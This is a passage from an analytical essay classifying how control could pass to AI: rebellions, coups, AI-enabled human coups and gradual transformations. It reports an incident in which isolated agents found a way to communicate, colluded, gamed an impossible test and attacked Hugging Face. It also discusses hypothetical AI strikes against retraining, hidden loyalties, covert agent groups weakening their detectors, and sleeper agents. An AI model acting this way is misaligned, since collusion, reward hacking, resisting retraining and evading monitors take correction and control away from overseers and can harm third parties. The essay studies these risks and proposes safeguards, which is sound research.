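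The schemes' coverage is poor, and most of the gaps concern gradual transfers of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets passive loss of control aside, and Uuk and colleagues and Stix and colleagues make much the same omission. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that safety engineers use to find hazards in complex systems, but it does not yet fully address systems with many AI agents or with no single controller. Each omission is defensible, because slow and diffuse processes are hard to study, but together they could give the impression that single misbehaving systems are the main cause of loss of control. The 2021 scheme includes a slow handover, but all seven of its scenarios involve misaligned AI that gains control, so it does not cover the cases Chin and colleagues describe,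 in which people lose control and no AI gains it.

The third test is the hardest because the ministry could not infer from eight years of good records whether its systems will ever resist, since a treacherous turn is possible. Active and passive loss may look the same until somebody tries to take control back. The cause of misalignment is just as hard to see from outside. Even a correct label may not last, because a gradual path can turn abrupt if people push back in the ways Jedlička describes.

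Ministers could learn something by trying to take control back early and on a small scale. If they replaced five of the forty systems every year, they would replace all forty in eight years. This would give the government usable supplier records and staff who had carried out a switch. The replacements would not prove that the systems had good goals, even if they went smoothly, because a system could let five copies be replaced and wait, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

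Measuring the severity of a loss of control may be more practical than labelling its type. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers warning indicators and levels of severity, up to a fifth at which corrective measures no longer work. According to the paper, loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. An official can check whether corrections still work without first deciding whether the systems are resisting. But a system that hides its intentions could stay at a low level until it acts.

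The schemes do best on the fourth test. Active loss calls for tests of deception and limits on what a system may do without permission. Passive loss calls for trained staff and "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its employees rely on AI too heavily. Chin's division between upstream and downstream precautions is also useful because it identifies who has to act. The distinction between outer and inner misalignment matters less in a fast scenario, where there is no time to correct either. It can matter a great deal in a slow one, because developers may be able to patch a badly chosen objective for years, while a system that has learned to seek influence may get better at hiding that it does so.

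The line between "extremely costly" and "impossible" also affects what people should do, but where it falls depends partly on what they have already done, even if the systems behave in exactly the same way. If the ministry kept 300 buyers who could work by hand, it could switch off the forty systems and run supplies at half speed for three months. If it kept none, the army might run out of fuel in two weeks, while a replacement took six months to install.

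### What a single contrast hides

Barrett and colleagues list active or passive loss of control, intention, and speed as separate distinctions in the literature. But they put the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk under speed, although it concerns causes as well as pace. People easily assume that a fast takeover is deliberate and a slow one is unintended.

We can classify a transfer of control by whether it is abrupt, whether an AI system aims at control, and whether a single system is responsible. These three yes-or-no questions give eight possible combinations. In the usual "sudden" scenario all three answers are yes, and in the usual "gradual" one all three are no, so contrasting the two leaves out the other six combinations.

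Some of the six are quite plausible. One system might spend ten years recommending itself for each new government contract to gain more influence, which would be gradual, deliberate and the work of a single system. Or a purchasing system might cancel a large order by mistake, the suppliers' systems might respond by cancelling theirs, and by evening no official can restart deliveries. That would be abrupt, but it would involve many systems and none would have intended it. Two of the seven scenarios in the 2021 scheme also break the pattern, since "flash economy" combines a jump in capability with many systems, and "soft takeoff" combines steady growth with a single system.

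"Intent" is also ambiguous because it can refer to people or to AI. When Uuk and colleagues call a loss of control unintentional, they mean that no human intended it, though the AI may have pursued it skillfully. Chin also defines intent in terms of people, as the difference between misuse and accident, but explains his entry for sudden loss by saying that the AI need not be intentional. An official who reads that a loss was "unintentional" could wrongly conclude that there is no AI system to guard against.

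Using one contrast for all three questions also makes evidence seem to prove more than it does. If forecasters showed that AI capability would grow steadily for twenty years, they would weaken the case for the brain-in-a-box scenario, but they would not show that AI systems will never try to take control or that an attempt would be slow. Similarly, a ministry that regards its dependence on AI as a gradual problem may count the staff it has lost but never test whether the software would stop when ordered to.

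The number of systems affects the remedy, whether the takeover is abrupt or gradual. A government worried about one dominant system could split its contracts among five developers, so that no single refusal would stop all its supplies. If it is mainly worried about many systems reacting to one another's mistakes, splitting the contracts could make things worse, because each new supplier adds connections through which a mistake can spread.

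## When is a transfer of control a rebellion, a coup or a protracted transformation?

The terms "rebellion", "coup" and "protracted transformation" describe five features of a transfer of control: how fast it happens, who carries it out, what means they use, whether legal forms survive, and whether there is a decisive moment. Political scientists define these terms for human actors, but the same features help to classify transfers of control to AI.

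| | Rebellion | Coup | Protracted transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | AI systems that people use as subordinates | AI systems, or people using them, inside the state or its suppliers | Nobody in particular |
| **Means** | Open refusal, perhaps force | Illegal seizure of a few key positions | Laws, contracts and habit |
| **Time taken** | Hours to decades | Hours or days, perhaps after years of preparation | Years or decades |
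| **Legal forms** | The rebels defy them openly | Offices survive, but the rules about who directs them do not | They survive, and people follow them |
| **Decisive moment** | The first open refusal, though it may settle nothing | The seizure | None |

A single case may fit different labels at different times. The forty purchasing systems described earlier took control of a ministry's supplies through eight years of lawful contracts, which was a protracted transformation. Their week-long refusal to be replaced was a rebellion, because they openly defied the people they worked for. It would have become a coup if they had used their control of the army's fuel to decide which orders the army carried out. When a case has features of more than one label, who acts and by what means should usually count for more than how long the transfer takes, because the actors and their methods determine who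 can stop it.

### Rebellion

The popular image of an AI rebellion owes much to Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. Rossum's Universal Robots*, a 1920 Czech play. It gave English the word "robot", from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their masters. Čapek's robots are living workers made of synthetic organic matter. The factory's manager explains that the inventor left out everything that did not help with the work, because the best worker is the cheapest one. Ten years later, the world economy runs on robots and human births are falling. A specially modified robot then orders the others to exterminate humanity, in a manifesto that ends "Work must not cease!" (quoted in the summary *RUR*). They kill everyone in the factory except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

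In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots' revolt follows a protracted transformation. By the time the robots attack, humanity has spent ten years making itself unnecessary. The robots still depend on people to make more of them, because one of the humans has burned the formula. During the siege, the managers wonder whether they should have built national robots that could not understand one another. A government that buys AI from several developers and limits how the systems communicate is applying much the same idea.

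A rebellion by AI workers in use today or soon would probably look more like a strike. Suppose a port uses 3,000 AI agents to assign berths and move containers. One morning they all stop working and say they will resume when the port cancels its plan to retrain them. The port knows at once that something is wrong and who is responsible. Whether it has to give in depends on how long it can unload ships without the agents. A system that could win by surprise would have little reason to rebel openly, so open rebellion is most likely from systems that are impatient or that believe people cannot do without them.

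An AI system can refuse an order without rebelling. A military drone that rejects a general's order to fire on parliament is obeying the law, and people who worry about coups want drones to refuse such orders.

The warning sign is coordination, such as many agents refusing the same instruction at once or exchanging messages that their work does not require. The natural safeguards are staff who can take over the work and an off-switch that works without the system's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposes hard-coding a remote off-switch into autonomous weapons, so that it would work even if a weapon's neural network had learned the wrong behavior.

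### A coup by AI systems

An AI system can do an official's job without holding office. Suppose one system drafts, authenticates and delivers a defence ministry's orders. It could withhold the orders it didn't want the army to follow and forge others. The minister, the courts and the constitution would all remain in place, and most citizens might not notice any change for some time.

An AI system could stage a coup without controlling the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other units from intervening. Plotters often do this by making success look inevitable, since few officers want to resist alone. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser, and a group of officers hacks it so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support. An AI adviser pursuing its own goals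 could make the same claim without being hacked.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of the AI that companies use internally, includes the AI itself among the actors who might carry out a coup. It adds that an AI's consolidation of power might escape notice because it looks natural and beneficial. The AI could make thousands of small changes to what information people see and how they reach decisions. The means and duration would resemble those of a protracted transformation, but a single actor would be behind it. Who acts may be the most important of the five features, and it is also the easiest to get wrong.

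Officials can watch for one model holding several key positions. A model that relays the army's messages, checks its officers' identities and guides its weapons could stage a coup alone. Governments can divide these jobs among systems from different developers and keep a way for people to confirm orders with one another directly.

### Coups by people who use AI

The Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar is mainly about human plotters. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group, or even one person, seizes power using AI in place of human supporters. The report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

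Forethought starts from the premise that even dictators need other people. The essay *Extreme power concentration* also observes that rulers have needed soldiers, who could refuse orders, and officials, who could stall. Forethought identifies three ways AI could remove this check.

An AI workforce could become loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. During a crisis, a head of state who is also commander-in-chief might insist that military robots obey his orders. The developers, in a hurry, train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order. A rule that prevents this is hard to write because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis different authorities may disagree about what the law requires.

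AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. Suppose a company's chief executive has replaced most of the researchers with AI systems that do as he says. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the one after it with the same hidden loyalty, and eventually one of these systems designs the army's robots. An inspection when the army buys the robots may come years too late. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought describes today's deception as basic and easy to discover. Deception might stay discoverable, since detection will improve too. The danger is greatest if the auditors have weaker AI than the company they audit, or cannot see its training data.

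Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. Rising costs, faster AI-driven research or a government merger of AI projects could further reduce the number of leading developers. Access may also narrow within each developer. Companies will restrict dangerous models to fewer employees, but a chief executive could demand an exemption for himself, and once AI does the research, there may be few researchers left who need access.

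Outsiders might not see how far ahead such a group was. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and suppose that AI researchers raise this to nine times. A year of progress at the old pace then takes half a year, because 9^0.5 = 3. If the public receives each model six months late, the company's private algorithms would be three times as efficient as the public ones, compared with about 1.7 times at the old pace. All of this could come from better software, so nobody outside would see the company buying more chips. (Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but a ninefold yearly gain is really only twice as fast as a threefold one.)

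These risk factors reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him can use it to build systems that are secretly loyal to him.

### The routes to power, and Forethought's safeguards

Forethought describes four routes that use military AI and a fifth that relies on more familiar methods.

| Route | What the plotters need | Main safeguard proposed |
|---|---|---|
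| Flawed command structure | Military AI that puts one person's orders above the law | Divide command among many officers, or require several approvals |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | A hidden loyalty that survives the army's checks | Use AI from several independent projects to design and run the weapons |
| Hacking | Far better cyber capabilities than the defenders have | Use the best cyber AI to secure critical systems first |
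| Secret build-up of a private force | AI that can design and manufacture weapons without human workers | Put weapons research, and factories that could switch to weapons, under government oversight |
| Conventional coup or backsliding | A large advantage in strategy, persuasion or legal analysis | Share these capabilities widely and ban partisan use of government AI |

Only the first three routes require the state to have automated its forces. In the fourth, a company with a near monopoly on advanced AI builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make small drones that can attack officials. The fifth could happen with an entirely human army. A president might use AI to win elections by a landslide, prosecute opponents selectively and find gaps in the constitution, until he could dissolve the legislature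 with little resistance.

The safeguards are rules about how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and steps to spread power among more people. The rules would go into contracts and model specs, the documents in which developers describe how their systems should behave. They would require AI to follow the law, for instance, and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Forethought also tentatively suggests barring autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a domestic revolt.

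To enforce the rules, developers would train models to refuse requests that break them. They would also record how people use the models, because someone preparing a coup may make a hundred requests that each look like ordinary lobbying. Auditors would search for hidden objectives, using access to the model's internals, its training data and preferably the code. Security measures would have to work against the company's own executives. Different teams could control different stages of development, and staff could take a digital fingerprint of each finished model to detect later tampering. A red team would then try to insert a secret loyalty and see whether anyone caught it.

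Spreading power means telling employees, auditors and legislators from all the major parties what the most capable systems can do and who is using them. It also means sharing access to the systems, and avoiding a single national AI project unless other risks make one necessary.

A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards, as Forethought accepts. Davidson and his co-authors reply that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. This is their weaker argument, since a government that can threaten to nationalise the supplier has other ways of getting what it wants. Their stronger argument is that many leaders are opportunists. Someone who would use a loyal robot army if he had one may still be unwilling to spend five years dismantling safeguards to get it.

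Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a scenario published by the AI Futures Project that draws heavily on Forethought's report, shows how a coup can use the methods of a slower process. A chief executive plants secret loyalties in successive models, and government-ordered mergers then eliminate rival companies. The secret loyalties make this a coup, but it would look like competition policy to someone following the news.

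### When the ruler is a figurehead

An AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover can follow nearly the same path. In both, AI systems behave well under testing, spread into the government and the army, and act once people can no longer stop them. In a coup, a person planted a hidden loyalty in the systems, while in a takeover the systems picked up a hidden goal in training. An auditor looking for hidden objectives may not need to know in advance which it is. Monitoring, transparency and strong internal security also help against both.

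The outcomes differ because a human ruler remains in charge after an AI-enabled coup, provided that the AI is loyal to him. If the AI is deceptively misaligned, Forethought expects that the coup could succeed for a while, until the AI took over.

It could be very hard to tell when this second change had happened. A general might seize the presidency with AI help and then replace his human allies with AI systems, because those allies are the people most able to overthrow him. The systems would then write his briefings, guard his palace and carry out his orders. As long as he only wanted things they were willing to provide, such as a new motorway, he couldn't tell whether they were loyal.

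By the definition of control used at the start, the usurper rules only if he can change his goals and still reliably achieve them. He could test this by ordering something that the AI systems would resist if they had goals of their own, such as their replacement by a rival product. But he would need someone to check that the replacement had taken place, and he has dismissed everyone who could. The sensible precaution is to keep some human officials with independent access to the facts, though they could expose him as well as his AI systems.

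The figurehead could be an elected president. A power-seeking AI could persuade or manipulate him, and through him use the police, the army and the intelligence services without having to build anything. To his ministers, he might look like any president taking more power in a crisis. The events would fit the label of a self-coup, but they might also amount to an AI takeover, because the label describes how power changed hands in public and may not identify who has it now.

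### The advantage of already being president

In 2026, a critic argued that the easiest way to seize permanent power with AI is to be the head of government already, and that writers on AI risk spend too much time on drone armies and secret laboratories. The security services answer to the head of government and usually carry out even doubtful orders in an emergency, which a rapid AI transition would be. Courts and legislatures may object months later, when nobody can undo the action. The leader needs few active helpers as long as potential opponents don't resist, and each step can be ambiguous enough that waiting seems safer to them. By the same argument, an AI company that wanted power itself would do better to win over a president than to secretly build an army.

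One objection is that coups hardly ever happen in stable democracies. The critic replied that this leaves out backsliding, which is the likelier danger. Wealth and stability have not always prevented coups either. Argentina was among the world's richest countries before its long run of coups, and Chile was a stable democracy until its coup in 1973. Finally, elections restrain leaders who expect to face the voters again in two years, but they restrain them much less if everyone expects the balance of power to be settled within one year.

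The argument is convincing about where a seizure of power would be easiest, but less so about whether the power would last, because a president's orders still pass through people until he has replaced them. Some democracies have also come through wars with their institutions intact, although their citizens usually expected normal politics to return afterwards. And a leader who gained permanent control of one state might still face a rival state with similarly strong AI.

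If the argument is right, some of the most useful warning signs are legal, such as a rule that military AI must give priority to the president's orders, or an emergency power with no end date. Giving the executive better AI than the courts and the legislature have would also be a mistake.

### Protracted transformation

The same office could gain power without any illegal order. According to LawAI, which studies law and AI, every US administration from Ford's onwards has argued for broad executive powers, and new technology has helped the executive to expand. The telegraph and the railway, for example, let governments control large territories from the centre. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to eventually take over work from federal employees, under this administration or a later one. A discussion in Executive Functions, a newsletter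 about presidential power, suggests that AI agents that can operate a computer could do a large part of the work, because officials manage much of the executive branch through memos and emails.

Suppose a president lawfully replaces half the staff of each agency with AI over six years. Congress funds it every year, and the courts uphold it. At first, power passes from civil servants to the president, because fewer people are left who might delay or question his instructions. If the systems become too complex for his office to supervise, power then passes from the president to the AI. The contracts and budgets may look the same throughout, so an observer who checks only whether each step is lawful will miss both changes.

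A better warning sign is a fall in the number of people who could refuse. Forethought is especially worried about automation in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. An electoral commission that loses its experienced staff may be unable to reject a false result, while the same loss at a tax office may mean poor service to the public.

Since a protracted transformation has no decisive moment, one safeguard is to schedule moments of decision. A legislature could let each authority it gives to AI expire after three years unless it votes to renew it. Before each vote, the agency using the AI system would have to run the service without it for a week. Legislators might still renew everything out of habit, but they would know roughly what would happen if they refused, and opponents would have a date on which to object.

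### Safeguards that conflict

A precaution against one kind of transfer can make another more likely. Forethought wants developers to share AI that is good at strategy, ideally with the public, and otherwise with legislators, auditors and all political parties. This makes a coup harder, because if only the president's office can analyse a 2,000-page emergency bill overnight, the opposition may not find the dangerous clause in time. But if every party, court and newspaper comes to rely on AI to read bills, they may all stop employing people who can read them unaided. Wide access would then protect the country against its president but speed up its dependence on AI. Using several developers' systems reduces the risk that they all miss the same clause, but it doesn't preserve human skills, which legislatures would have to fund separately.

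Sharing access also has limits when the capabilities are themselves dangerous. Forethought weighs the risk of a coup against the risk that terrorists or hostile states obtain a capability. The risk of a coup is very high if only one person has access, and the risk of misuse rises if everyone does. Giving no one access is safe only if nobody can get around the restriction, because the first person who does will have sole access. For military and cyber AI, Forethought therefore favours a limited group of overseers who can watch one another. A single national project involves a similar trade-off. It might be better protected against theft and under less pressure to race, but it would leave the state with only one supplier and no equally capable outsider to audit that supplier.

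The hardest conflict is over obedience. Stix and colleagues mention that developers could train AI systems not to strike. Such a workforce would be unlikely to rebel, but it is also what a coup leader would want. If developers instead train military AI to refuse illegal orders, somebody has to decide which orders are illegal. If the AI decides, it has a veto over the army, which is itself a limited transfer of control. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use the army to stage a coup, as Forethought points out. The report's most confident advice is to test the systems in advance on an enormous number of difficult cases, which would reduce surprises but would not settle who should decide which orders are illegal.

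Off-switches also involve a trade-off between preventing rebellions and preventing coups. Letting one officer shut down every autonomous weapon in a minute is a good defence against a rebellion, but that officer could also help a coup by disabling the units that would have defended the government. Requiring five people to agree makes this misuse harder, but gives a rebellion more time to spread before all five can be reached.

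## Where do analogies with human political movements fail?

People who call an AI takeover a coup or a rebellion often base their predictions on the human kind. For example, they may expect the plotters to have trouble winning over the rest of the army, or the new rulers to still need farmers and tax collectors. These predictions depend on facts about human beings, not all of which hold for AI systems.

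### Getting others to join

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that whether a coup succeeds depends largely on what officers expect other officers to do. Most officers want to avoid fighting one another, so they try to join the side they expect the others to join. Plotters therefore try to seize the radio station early and announce that they have already won. If officers believe the announcement, one who likes the president may make the same choice as one who detests him.

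Suppose an army has ten battalion commanders, and each will join a coup only if he expects at least five others to join. If they all expect the coup to fail, nobody joins and it fails. If they all expect it to succeed, all ten join, even though nobody's opinion of the president has changed.

Mutinies seem to spread in the same way. An essay republished by Brewminate (2026) describes how the head of the rebellion against Tunisia's President Ben Ali brought over two more units by pretending to act on orders. His colleagues later realised he had lied, but stayed on his side. The essay gives more weight to the officers' wish to avoid killing one another than to unpaid wages, which may start a mutiny but don't explain why loyal officers go along with it.

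*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, argues that people would be powerless to control AI far more capable than themselves. In an online discussion of the text, a critic objected that the US military could overthrow the civilian government but does not, even though nobody can read or edit generals' minds. Another reader replied that the US military is not a single actor, and that a faction attempting a coup would have to gather its forces before the police stopped it and then hold on to power without democratic legitimacy. The critic answered that soldiers follow their generals' orders and that juntas do take power.

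One participant then used the point about factions to criticise people who worry that "the AI" will launch a coup. There might be a billion copies of a model, the participant argued, and they would have to organise, avoid detection and stay in power afterwards. The participant did expect AI systems to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but lawfully and fairly smoothly, for example by gaining legal rights and working within existing institutions.

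The main reply was that copies are not like officers, since a general cannot copy himself. A company can run one model millions of times, and every copy has the same weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves), so the copies start out with nearly the same values. *AGIs as collectives* points out that developers would have good reasons to make these copies and to let them share what they learn.

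Suppose 1,000 AI agents each have a 10% chance of joining a plot that needs at least 500 of them. If they decide independently, about 100 will join, and the chance that 500 do is practically zero. If they always decide alike, the average is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 join.

However, copies of an AI system may not all make the same decisions. If each copy cares only about passing its own test, they want different things, even though they would describe their goals in the same words. They also do different jobs and read different material, which could lead them to disagree, just as people disagree about politics despite sharing nearly all their genes.

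Even so, AI systems might not need to coordinate any better than people do, since people have managed hundreds of coups.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran its models through a set of hacking exercises. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group.)

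Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve because of an error in the test, but they still tried to get a passing score. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the exercises, but they expected the scoring program to also check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to get around.

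The agents divided up the work. One became an organiser and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Others acted as recruiters for experiments that were likely to ruin an agent's own chance of passing. They looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several did, and their runs ended early. The agents also developed conventions for claiming tasks and vetoing risky steps, though their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

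Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked what that agent was called so that people could honour it.

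This is good evidence that AI agents would find it easier than people do to act together. Human plotters spend months sounding one another out, while these agents built a large joint project within days. But the agents needed a way to communicate. They sent thousands of messages, duplicated one another's work and argued, rather than silently predicting what their copies would do. Isolating agents from one another is therefore still a defence, although OpenAI believed it was already doing so.

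The 90% figure describes agents that had already spent hours cheating together, not copies in general. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never appeared on the board, perhaps because they never found it. All the models came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. It also doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from shared weights and how much from a shared predicament. If an employer gave 1,200 human contractors an unsolvable exam and an anonymous chat room, they would probably compare notes too, though perhaps fewer would attack another company.

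The incident also does not show that AI agents seek political power, since these agents were pursuing a test score. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say the report notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions. One reader still criticised OpenAI's terms of access as far too restrictive and wanted outside investigators to have the same powers as plane crash investigators.

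Cotra takes a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She imagines a covert group of agents inside an AI company that recruits each new model and weakens the systems meant to detect it. As staff hand over more work, the group would come to control the company, and eventually the governments and armies that depend on it. A commenter understood her to be forecasting only the first step, a covert foothold, within six months. This narrower forecast is easier to defend, because the later steps require agents to keep a common purpose through several generations of models, and the agents in July had kept theirs for less than a week.

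### Cooperation without a grievance

Human movements have to deal with free riding. If a strike succeeds, workers who kept working get the pay rise too, so each has a reason to let the others take the risk. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Movements overcome it with a shared grievance, a common identity and social pressure.

Cotra was surprised that the agents in the July incident did not free ride. They were often eager to help their "peers", even when this did nothing for their own tasks. Olcott (2026) suggests in *AI for the Common Good* that the incident may hold a lesson about solidarity. The behaviour resembles solidarity, including the appeals to volunteer for the good of the group, but its cause may be quite different.

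Redwood Research's *AI swarms are starting to pose indirect* offers two explanations for why an agent might seek help from others. Developers train models to hand parts of a job to subagents, which may leave the models in the habit of looking for others to work with. Alternatively, the agent may have worked out that help would be useful for its task. Neither explanation requires the agent to have a grievance. The paper suggests more tentatively that agents may also contact others to offer help, though the OpenAI agents do not seem to have started that way.

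The reason an AI system seeks control affects how people should respond. An employer can often end a strike with a pay rise, and governments have placated many movements by granting some of their demands. *Consider granting AIs freedom* applies similar reasoning to AI. If the law let AI systems pursue their goals openly, they would have less reason to deceive people and more reason to bargain. This could work for a system that wants things it can own or trade, but a system that wants only a high score on a test would gain nothing from the right to own property.

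OpenAI could have removed much of the motive in July by taking the impossible exercises out of the test, which is a little like settling a grievance. But an AI developer facing a revolt can also retrain its models, which no employer can do to strikers and which has no equivalent in politics. Retraining may fail, or may teach a model to hide the behaviour.

Agents, like people, need a common problem and a way to find one another. But among people, the common problem usually causes anger long before it causes a revolt, and police and politicians can see that anger in leaflets and meetings. The agents' common problem was a mistake in a test, which nobody would have noticed by watching for discontent.

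### Who can withdraw from whom

Rulers fall when the people they depend on stop working for them. The Forking Paths' *How Tyrants Fall* notes that Muammar Gaddafi's golden gun was of little use to him, because a dictator who needs his own gun has already lost. *A new book, “How Tyrants Fall,” explains what keeps strongmen awake* describes two cases from 2024. Sheikh Hasina left office in Bangladesh after her army refused to keep suppressing student protests, and Bashar al-Assad fled Syria when his security forces dissolved during an armed rebellion.

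Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end rulers' dependence on people. It would also create a new dependence on AI, so different parties would be able to withhold something as AI took over more of the work.

| How much of the work AI does | What people can withhold | What AI systems can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Labour, taxes and military service | Almost nothing |
| Much, but people still run power stations and chip factories | Electricity, chips and repairs | Payments, deliveries and software |
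| Nearly all, including its own upkeep | Land, if anyone still respects their title to it | Everything the society runs on |

By the last row of this table, people resisting AI are closer to a dictator than to the protesters they often imagine themselves to be. Like a dictator, they can give any order but have to rely on others, in this case AI systems, to carry it out. Strikes and mass refusal, the methods that worked against Hasina, would then be available mainly to AI systems.

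Participants in the *Compendium* discussion disagreed about how people would fare at that point. One argued that people's labour might be worth nothing, or less than nothing if they slowed the machines down, so nobody would profit from keeping them prosperous. Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because that one has limited time. But a company that can cheaply copy its AI workers may get more from another copy than from a human employee. The commenter thought such companies would want people only for their land, and compared this with the enclosures in England, when landowners fenced off commons that villagers had used for grazing.

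Comparative advantage could still leave people with something to sell, since computing power would be limited. But it doesn't guarantee that their earnings would buy enough food.

Another participant thought that AI systems would have no more reason to respect human rights than people have to respect those of stray dogs, unless some of the systems cared about people. The reply was that AI systems would inherit institutions that people had built and could talk to those people, whereas dogs did not found the institutions people live under. Tradition can protect people who have lost their power, as it has protected the British royal family. But the British public liked having a royal family, or at least had little to gain by getting rid of it, and the same might not be true of AI systems and humanity.

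### After the seizure

The Bell's *Putin's regime could fall if he loses the support* lists three main outcomes of a human coup: a military dictatorship, a new leader whom the army supports, and democratisation. About two in three coups against dictatorships bring down the whole political system. Many countries then fall into a "coup trap", in which one seizure of power follows another.

Military officers who take power still need civil servants to collect taxes, soldiers to obey, and usually foreign governments to lend them money. These people can press for elections, and sometimes they get them. An AI system that ran its own power stations and factories would probably face no such pressure. Until it did run them, it would have to keep a human workforce alive and reasonably cooperative, so the early months of an AI takeover might look more like an ordinary dictatorship than the later years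 would.

Human rulers also die. By one count, 11 of the world's roughly 55 authoritarian leaders in 2015 were at least 69 years old. An AI system could in principle keep running with the same goals for as long as it had hardware.

An AI that had taken control might still not be safe from rivals. A new model with different goals could threaten it, as it had once threatened people, but refusing to build new models would mean giving up any improvements they might bring. If there is a coup trap for AI systems, they may keep displacing one another without control ever returning to people.

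### A proof that dictators cannot exist

The argument that imperfect control naturally leads to rebellion would contradict most of recorded political history. *Without Fundamental Advances, Rebellion and Coup d’État are the Inevitable Outcomes*, a deadpan parody posted on the LessWrong forum in 2024, makes this point by copying the structure of a serious post which argues that misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcome of training powerful AI.

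The parody is about countries with at least about 150,000 people, which is 1,000 times Dunbar's number (the roughly 150 people with whom one person can keep up stable relationships). To run its industries and armies, such a country needs organisations that pursue outcomes. These organisations will meet new circumstances and develop new abilities, which shifts power in dangerous ways. The ruler secures their loyalty through fear, but fear is imprecise and leaves many aspects of loyalty undetermined. He also cannot watch them all. By this reasoning, rebellion is inevitable, and a survey of history should find few or no dictators or absolute monarchs.

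Many rulers have had imprecise control over their subordinates without being overthrown, so imprecise control alone does not show that subordinates will rebel. That also depends on whether they can coordinate, whether they expect to win, and whether they would be better off afterwards. Any argument that AI will rebel simply because training is an imprecise way to instil goals leaves out the same factors. Carlsmith's conditions, described earlier, are one attempt to address them.

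Some readers accepted the joke but disputed the history. One pointed out that the original says "default" where the parody says "inevitable", and thought that coups and rebellions were nearly common enough to count as the default. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz write in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that popular revolt is a growing danger to dictators, in addition to elite coups, which have long been the greatest danger. Other readers noted that most rebellions fail, and that successful ones have usually installed another dictator.

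The survival of dictators is less reassuring the longer humanity needs to keep control of its AI systems. A dictator who runs a 5% risk of losing power each year has a 36% chance of still being in office after twenty years, and many people would accept those odds for a life of luxury. If humanity ran the same annual risk with its AI systems, it would have less than a 1% chance of keeping control for a century. Dictators also often survive their overthrow and go into exile with money, whereas an AI takeover might leave people nowhere to go.

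One reader objected that a crowd of people is generally less clever than its cleverest members, whereas a population of superintelligent systems would be cleverer than any human ruler. Another replied that dictators control large numbers of people somewhat cleverer than themselves. That works partly because the dictator can understand what his informers tell him, which he might not if the gap in intelligence were much larger.

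People would have some advantages that no dictator has had. They could inspect an AI system's weights and read its messages. They might also have weaker AI systems they trusted, and might already have seen weaker systems betray people. But no human could read all those messages, so people would have to ask AI to do it, and they would depend on those AI systems as dictators depend on their informers. The investigators of the July incident were already in this position, with more than a thousand very long transcripts to read in six days.

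The parody is a good answer to claims of inevitability, but dictators have stayed in power largely because their subordinates could not trust one another. If AI agents join in as readily as they did in July, this protection may be much weaker.

### Conquerors

Some writers prefer to compare an AI takeover to conquest rather than rebellion, because conquerors have taken over societies much larger than their own forces. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo used Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as precedents and argued that a modest lead in technology, experience and cunning could be enough. Other writers add the East India Company.

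| Conqueror | Force | Local help | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 men at first | Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs | Spain ruled Mexico for 300 years |
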